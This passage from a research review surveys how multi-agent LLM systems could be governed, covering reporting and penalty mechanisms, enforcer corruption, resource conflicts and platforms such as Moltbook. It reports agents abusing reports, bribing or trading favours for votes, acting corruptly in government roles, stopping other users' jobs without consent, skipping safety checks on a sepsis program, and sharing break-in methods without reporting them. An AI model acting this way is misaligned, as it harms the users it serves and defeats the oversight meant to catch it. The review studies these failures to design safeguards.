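Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of rule-breaking agents and the share of rule-abiding agents that each mechanism removed over the rounds. They classified agents by their behavior, so a fine-tuned agent that never broke a rule counted as rule-abiding. In the table, random removal would score 1. If the two shares rise in constant proportion, a score of 2 means the mechanism removes rule-breakers at twice the rate of other agents.

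| Environment | Uncooperative agents | Remove on report | Check | Remove false accusers | Weight by record | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| | Win at all costs | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| | Hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| | Order to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
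| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| | Win at all costs | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| | Hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| | Order to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| | Win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| | Hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
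| | Order to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No mechanism was best in every setting, but the escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12. Removing false accusers was best in five settings, all with agents whose prompts encouraged them to abuse reports, because these agents file so many false reports that the mechanism soon removes them. With fine-tuned chatbots, though, the same mechanism removed rule-abiding agents faster than rule-breakers.

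Removing false accusers scores higher than escalation on average over all 12 settings, at 3.03 against 2.76. But escalation's worst score is 1.77, compared with 0.72 for removing false accusers, which matters to a designer who doesn't know which kind of uncooperative agent will turn up.

The smaller differences may be due to chance. With fine-tuned social media agents, the escalating version scored 2.76 with eight random seeds but 3.40 in a separate test with four. The score also doesn't reflect how many agents a mechanism removes. A mechanism that removed 4% of rule-breakers and 1% of other agents would score about 4, higher than the roughly 2.7 for one that removed 80% and 30%, though most designers would probably consider the first nearly useless.

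A single score can also hide harm to cooperative agents. On a social media platform whose agents were told to win at all costs, escalation and removing false accusers eventually caught about the same share of rule-breakers. But the platform lost roughly twice the share of rule-abiding agents when it removed false accusers as it did under escalation.

### The cost of honest mistakes

Escalating penalties are the same for an honest agent's mistakes as for a saboteur's lies. After one rejected report, an agent needs six upheld ones to return to its starting score. After two it needs 18, and after three, 36. The agent keeps its place, which is much better than removal, but other agents are less likely to act on its warnings.

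This problem grows with time because old mistakes never stop counting in the formula. An honest agent whose reports are right 95% of the time would score 0.20 after 1,000 reports, almost the same as a saboteur with four false reports out of ten, which would score 0.21. A 15-round simulation is too short for this to matter much, but a permanent platform would have to let old mistakes expire, and a saboteur could then wait for its record to clear.

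The checker will make some of the mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters as the checker to keep the cost down, and no agent in their simulations tried to fool it directly. More capable judges also disagreed about the same rules. GPT-5-mini, which classified the agents for the results table, missed 20% to 24% of the rule-breakers that a more expensive judge identified. Escalation reduced the cost of checking in eight of the 12 settings, which might leave money for a better checker, but in one setting it cost 71% more than checking every report.

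Alechina, Halpern and colleagues propose a way to decide borderline cases without relying on one judge, for communities such as Wikipedia where members can legitimately disagree. They use peer prediction, which rewards reviewers according to how their judgements compare with those of other reviewers. This suits a community where most reviewers are honest and independent, so it is a poor fit for copies of one model, which are not independent of each other.

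The experiments by Ye and Steinhardt also had only two kinds of agent and one penalty, permanent removal. An agent that usually behaves well but exaggerates in one advertisement counts as a rule-breaker and can be permanently removed. Temporary suspension would let wrongly accused agents return, though it would also let rule-breakers back in.

A false accusation can do damage even if nobody removes the accused agent. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how LLM agents damage correct work when they are falsely blamed for a fault. In the test, the agent can't access the evidence that would clear it, so the sensible response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. An agent that accepts the blame may instead try to fix something that was working, so a saboteur could hurt a rival by sending it false complaints.

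### Revenge and captured enforcers

People who punish cooperators may be taking direct revenge, but the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations could not, because they never learned who had reported them. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) notes that in evolutionary models, punishment can stop helping cooperation once players can also use it against cooperators.

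LLM agents have shown less sign of revenge than people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, two of the six model sizes tested punished high contributors heavily in the first round, before they had been punished themselves. The largest model mostly punished low contributors. Hiding an accuser's name may therefore protect the accuser less from ordinary LLM agents than from people, but it would still help against an agent instructed to retaliate.

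However, secrecy can also make agents less likely to keep their promises. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a public goods game the power to punish and reward the others. When punished agents no longer learned who had punished them or why, and the others saw nothing, most models became slightly more likely to break their promises to contribute. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 0% to 2.4%. An institution could avoid some of this by publishing each penalty and the reason while keeping the accuser's name private.

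A central enforcer can punish without fearing revenge, but agents may try to bribe it. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes a public goods experiment in which people could bribe the player who punished others. Contributions were 25% lower than in the same game without bribery. Giving that player more power normally increases contributions, but with bribery it reduced them. Making everyone's behaviour public helped in some conditions, but backfired when the enforcer was weak and returns from the public pool were low.

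LLM agents also make private deals over enforcement. Seyedin and colleagues let agents elect a manager every five rounds. When the job came with a salary, five of the six models offered favours for votes, and three of those five made no such offers without one. Voters rarely corrected a bad choice. Groups running a single model never replaced their manager, and mixed groups did so in only four of 48 elections. The researchers ran each version only five times. Some of the deals may have helped the group coordinate, and while the deals are evidence of how agents compete for power, they are not evidence of how agents would use it to punish.

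*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) studied abuse of authority more directly by giving LLM agents government roles under three different structures. With GPT-5-mini, a judge model found corruption in 75% of runs under the worst structure and 30% under the best, which spread authority and oversight among several bodies. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates ranged from 60% to 0%. The best structure was the same for both models, but the worst was different.

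One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, was corrupt in every run under every structure, while the much more capable GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were corrupt less often. It is therefore odd that Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru take the Qwen result to suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm institutional safeguards. The safer conclusion is that good oversight does not help with every model.

Limiting what an enforcer can do may work better than trying to find an incorruptible one. In *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law* (Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher, 2023), groups of three citizens played a public goods game under an official who could punish them. In some groups, the official could deduct no more points than a citizen had withheld from the pool, so anyone who contributed everything was safe. Bribery reduced cooperation only in groups without this protection, even though free-riders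 in the protected groups could still bribe the official to escape punishment.

The software managing fishing on a lake could apply the same principle by rejecting any fine against an agent whose recorded catch was within its limit. This would be harder on a social media platform, which has no equivalent record of how deceptive an advertisement is.

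## Do the laboratory results apply to agents in real use?

Most of the experiments so far gave agents a game and told them how it was scored. An agent in real use works for somebody, and it may meet other people's agents only because they all need the same computer, calendar or budget. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated four workplaces where agents shared resources in this way. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent served every user. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. Nobody told the agents to be selfish or hostile, but the users' requests competed.

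In the first workplace, four to 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight, but it was too small for all of them. In the second, four programmers each wanted a fix included in a software release, but there was not enough time to test all the fixes. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to move a routine patient and find that patient a new slot. The table shows results as a percentage of the best possible outcome. For the clinic, this is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

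| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth workplace, personal assistants filled a shared food order or made a group booking, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

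Greed explains little of this, since the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10% as the groups sharing the computing budget grew from four to 16. GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did so. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a rule against it would protect individual users but might lower the group's total.

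The remedies that worked differed by workplace. An extra agent told to rank jobs by value improved the computing-budget results, even when it could only give advice. In the bookings, restricting the final order to one lead agent made no clear difference, because the problem was unread requests. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read it before ordering. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 bookings, 45.5% succeeded with no change and 73.1% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

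A coordinator is much like a mediator to which everyone has delegated. It has the same weakness in a mixed population, because competing owners would all have to trust it with their requests.

### When nobody checks the whole

Agents can neglect a shared responsibility even when they all have the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 of them had sepsis, the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

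One agent working alone usually favoured safety more than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less with two weaker models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to the team, running most combinations of model and team about 30 times. A group chat helped some models, but neither chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap with a single agent. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better, but not with every model. A written safety specification had a smaller and less consistent effect. Teams reliably matched a single agent only when they had both the safety lead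 and the specification.

The agents' transcripts suggest why. Team members tested the finished program less often than the single agent did, and when they found patients at risk, they less often tried to fix the problem. Once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to four. This is a correlation, and it was weaker in a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. Still, the pattern resembles the second-order free-rider problem in that each programmer could leave the check to someone else, although none gained by skipping it.

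The safety lead is a monitor with the power to act, like the monitors in many of the communities Ostrom studied. But these teams had no uncooperative agents, and giving one agent permission to change every file would be riskier if that agent might be hostile.

### Capacity left unused

Agents can also waste a resource by using too little of it. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, agents sent jobs to two simulated servers, one of which had recovered from a failure. In the main test, nine agents had one job each and one round left. The recovered server could handle six jobs and the other two. If m agents chose the recovered server and b chose the other, the group completed

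min(m, 6) + min(b, 2) jobs.

The official status report still listed the recovered server as down, so the researchers showed every agent a record of a job that server had just completed. Four of the five models then sent nearly all their jobs to it, finishing about six jobs and leaving the second server idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.88 jobs on average.

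The agents lost jobs because they all had the same information and responded to it in the same way, not because they faced a social dilemma. If eight agents choose the recovered server, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there and is certain to succeed at the other server. If each agent had independently chosen the recovered server 74% of the time, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

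Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised GPT-6.1 Sol from 6.00 jobs to 7.25 and Gemini from 5.04 to 7.25. Giving all nine agents the same number did not have this effect, and Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers. A rule that assigned each agent a server based on its number brought Haiku and Sol to 7.46. In GovSim, telling agents the sustainable catch did much to save the lake, but here the group needed a way to divide the work as well as accurate information. Fines would not have helped, because no agent had done anything wrong.

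### Agents in the open

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has some features of an institution. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes two of its rules. Agents must solve a disguised maths problem before others can see their posts, and the platform limits how often they can act.

Moltbook's identity check does a poor job of both keeping people out and recognizing AI agents. According to 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), people can pass it by hand or with a language model and then post automatically through an agent's account. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account that Moltbook briefly suspended for failing to prove that it was an AI, even though it wrote 6,224 comments in 11 days, some of them fractions of a second apart.

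10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first weeks and labelled 18.28% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were labelled manipulative, the category where human reviewers disagreed with the classifier most often. Clearly malicious posts, such as attempts to steal passwords, made up 1.48%. Two spam campaigns also got through, peaking at about 5,000 posts in one minute. A human moderator who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly 14 hours to read that minute's posts.

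Agents on Moltbook criticise each other. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts containing instructions drew a higher proportion of warnings than other posts. They identified instructions and warnings by keywords, including words as common as "do" and "use", so the categories are rough. *MoltNet* (2026) found that 60 communities discussed a type of automated post spreading through other parts of the site, and half of them complained about it. No penalty backs these norms, and neither study shows that the criticism changed any agent's behaviour. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) has daily records from before and after the sale, which could help researchers test the effect of any later change in the rules.

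Open registries have even less control over who joins. Xiong and colleagues found that only about 7% of the 173,473 agents registered under ERC-8004 by mid-May 2026 had a valid registration file listing at least one service. The standard provides for independent checks of agents' work, but that part was not yet running on any of the three blockchains they studied.

Trading went more smoothly in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel trial markets, some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, yet people rated both models' deals as equally fair. Hard bargaining is not an offence, but the result suggests that an institution that waits for complaints may miss harm, because people may not notice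 that they have lost out. The employees were also colleagues who would meet to swap the goods, so the results are weak evidence about trade between strangers.

Agents may also fail to report serious wrongdoing by other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents that used a message board to share ways of breaking into systems, and finds no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop this. Enforcement that relies on reports, like the mechanisms Ye and Steinhardt tested, would have had no reports to act on.

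### Which shortcuts matter?

Small changes in presentation can reverse a result. Ezaki and colleagues gave agents the same server data in a short layout and a longer one. The share of Haiku agents that tried the recovered server rose from 1.4% to 99.3%, and the share of GPT-6 Luna agents from 0.7% to 58.3%. Ballot wording had a similarly large effect on whether Rehm's agents accepted their own removal. But in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices once the analysis allowed for the seller's asking price. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should routinely vary how they describe the game, the agent's character and its memory before drawing conclusions.

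A result from only a few runs may also fail to repeat. In one set of 12 groups, showing Luna agents the record of the completed job saved about 1.8 jobs per group. In a later set of 24 groups with the same instructions and layout, the record made no clear difference, because more agents were already choosing the recovered server without it. Many of the rankings of institutions in earlier sections are based on fewer runs than this, and Ng and Shen's is based on one run per institution.

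Group size also matters, as the inactive agents in the computing experiment show. The number of rounds may matter as well. Many of the experiments with language models stopped after 12 or 15 rounds, while *The Memory Curse* (2026) ran classic dilemmas for up to 500 and argues that remembering more of the past makes agents less inclined to cooperate.

Leaving payoffs unstated seems to be less of a problem. In the software release, the coordinator had to infer which fixes mattered most, yet the order in which it merged them matched their true values for at least 97% of pairs of fixes. When separate agents did the work, the order matched for only 19% to 49% of pairs, so they failed to act on priorities that a single agent could work out.

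Assuming perfect observation is a more serious simplification. In GovSim, every agent sees every catch, but the assistants making group bookings often acted before reading messages they had already received. An institution that punished them for ignoring those messages would have mistaken a delay in reading for deliberate defiance.

It is harder to tell how much models rely on having read about these games. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) based the 24 tests in *M3-BENCH* on well-known games, partly because researchers know how people play them. The best models achieved better outcomes than the 50 human participants, which could reflect social skill or familiarity with the textbook answer. The defecting agents that cited the Nash equilibrium in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had evidently learned some game theory. A direct test would put the same payoffs into an unfamiliar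 story. Until somebody runs that test, failures in realistic workplaces deserve more weight than successes in the prisoner's dilemma.

Bad agents created with a prompt could also appear in real use. On Moltbook, people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so a hostile owner could do exactly what the experimenters did. But experiments that rely on prompts leave out other sources of trouble. Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned agents needed different enforcement from their prompted ones, and agents can come into conflict just by following ordinary instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test inspired by real use, in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without initially knowing about the others.

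Older findings can be too pessimistic about newer models on some tasks and too optimistic on others. The plain fishing lake has become easy for capable models. But Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent in the sepsis task and the smallest, three points, in the news recommender. Designers therefore have to retest an institution on tasks close to the real one whenever the models change.

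### What a real institution would need

In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues sorted the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Each calls for different rules. The agents that crowded onto one server needed a way to divide the work. Agents that stop each other's jobs need limits on what they can access and a penalty for exceeding them. Firms that collude need an outside regulator.

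All of these rules depend on machinery that the simulations provided automatically. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call it agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, and compare training an agent to teaching someone to drive.

The first requirement is identity. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent to a verified person or company. A trusted party could keep the name private and release it only when necessary, such as for a court case. ERC-8004 does not go this far. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that ERC-8004 gives an agent an identity within the protocol but not an economic one, which leaves room for the whitewashing and Sybil attacks described earlier.

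An institution also needs reliable logs, including evidence that work was completed, which most ERC-8004 ratings lack. Chan and colleagues suggest channels for people and agents to report incidents, but someone would still have to check the reports against a record that the accused agent cannot alter.

Somebody must then have the authority to act. A platform can suspend an account, and the owner of a shared server can refuse a request. Chan and colleagues also describe oversight layers, which let a person step in while an agent is working, and rollbacks, which undo what it has done. Rollbacks have the same limits as returning fish to the lake.

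Finally, a person or company has to answer for the agent, because AI agents are not legal entities and cannot be fined themselves. The user might share responsibility with a manager who reviewed the agent's work or with the company that employed them. The law is still unsettled, and the *Project Deal* report says that legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf do not yet exist.

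Chan and colleagues note that a company can benefit from oversight and rollbacks even if no others adopt them, while an agent's ID is of little use unless others recognise it. A company running its own agents already knows who owns them, can log what they do, can shut them down and can itself be sued. It could try a safety lead or a rule for sharing servers now. Agents from different companies have no common authority unless they meet on a platform that provides one, and their goals are also likely to differ the most.
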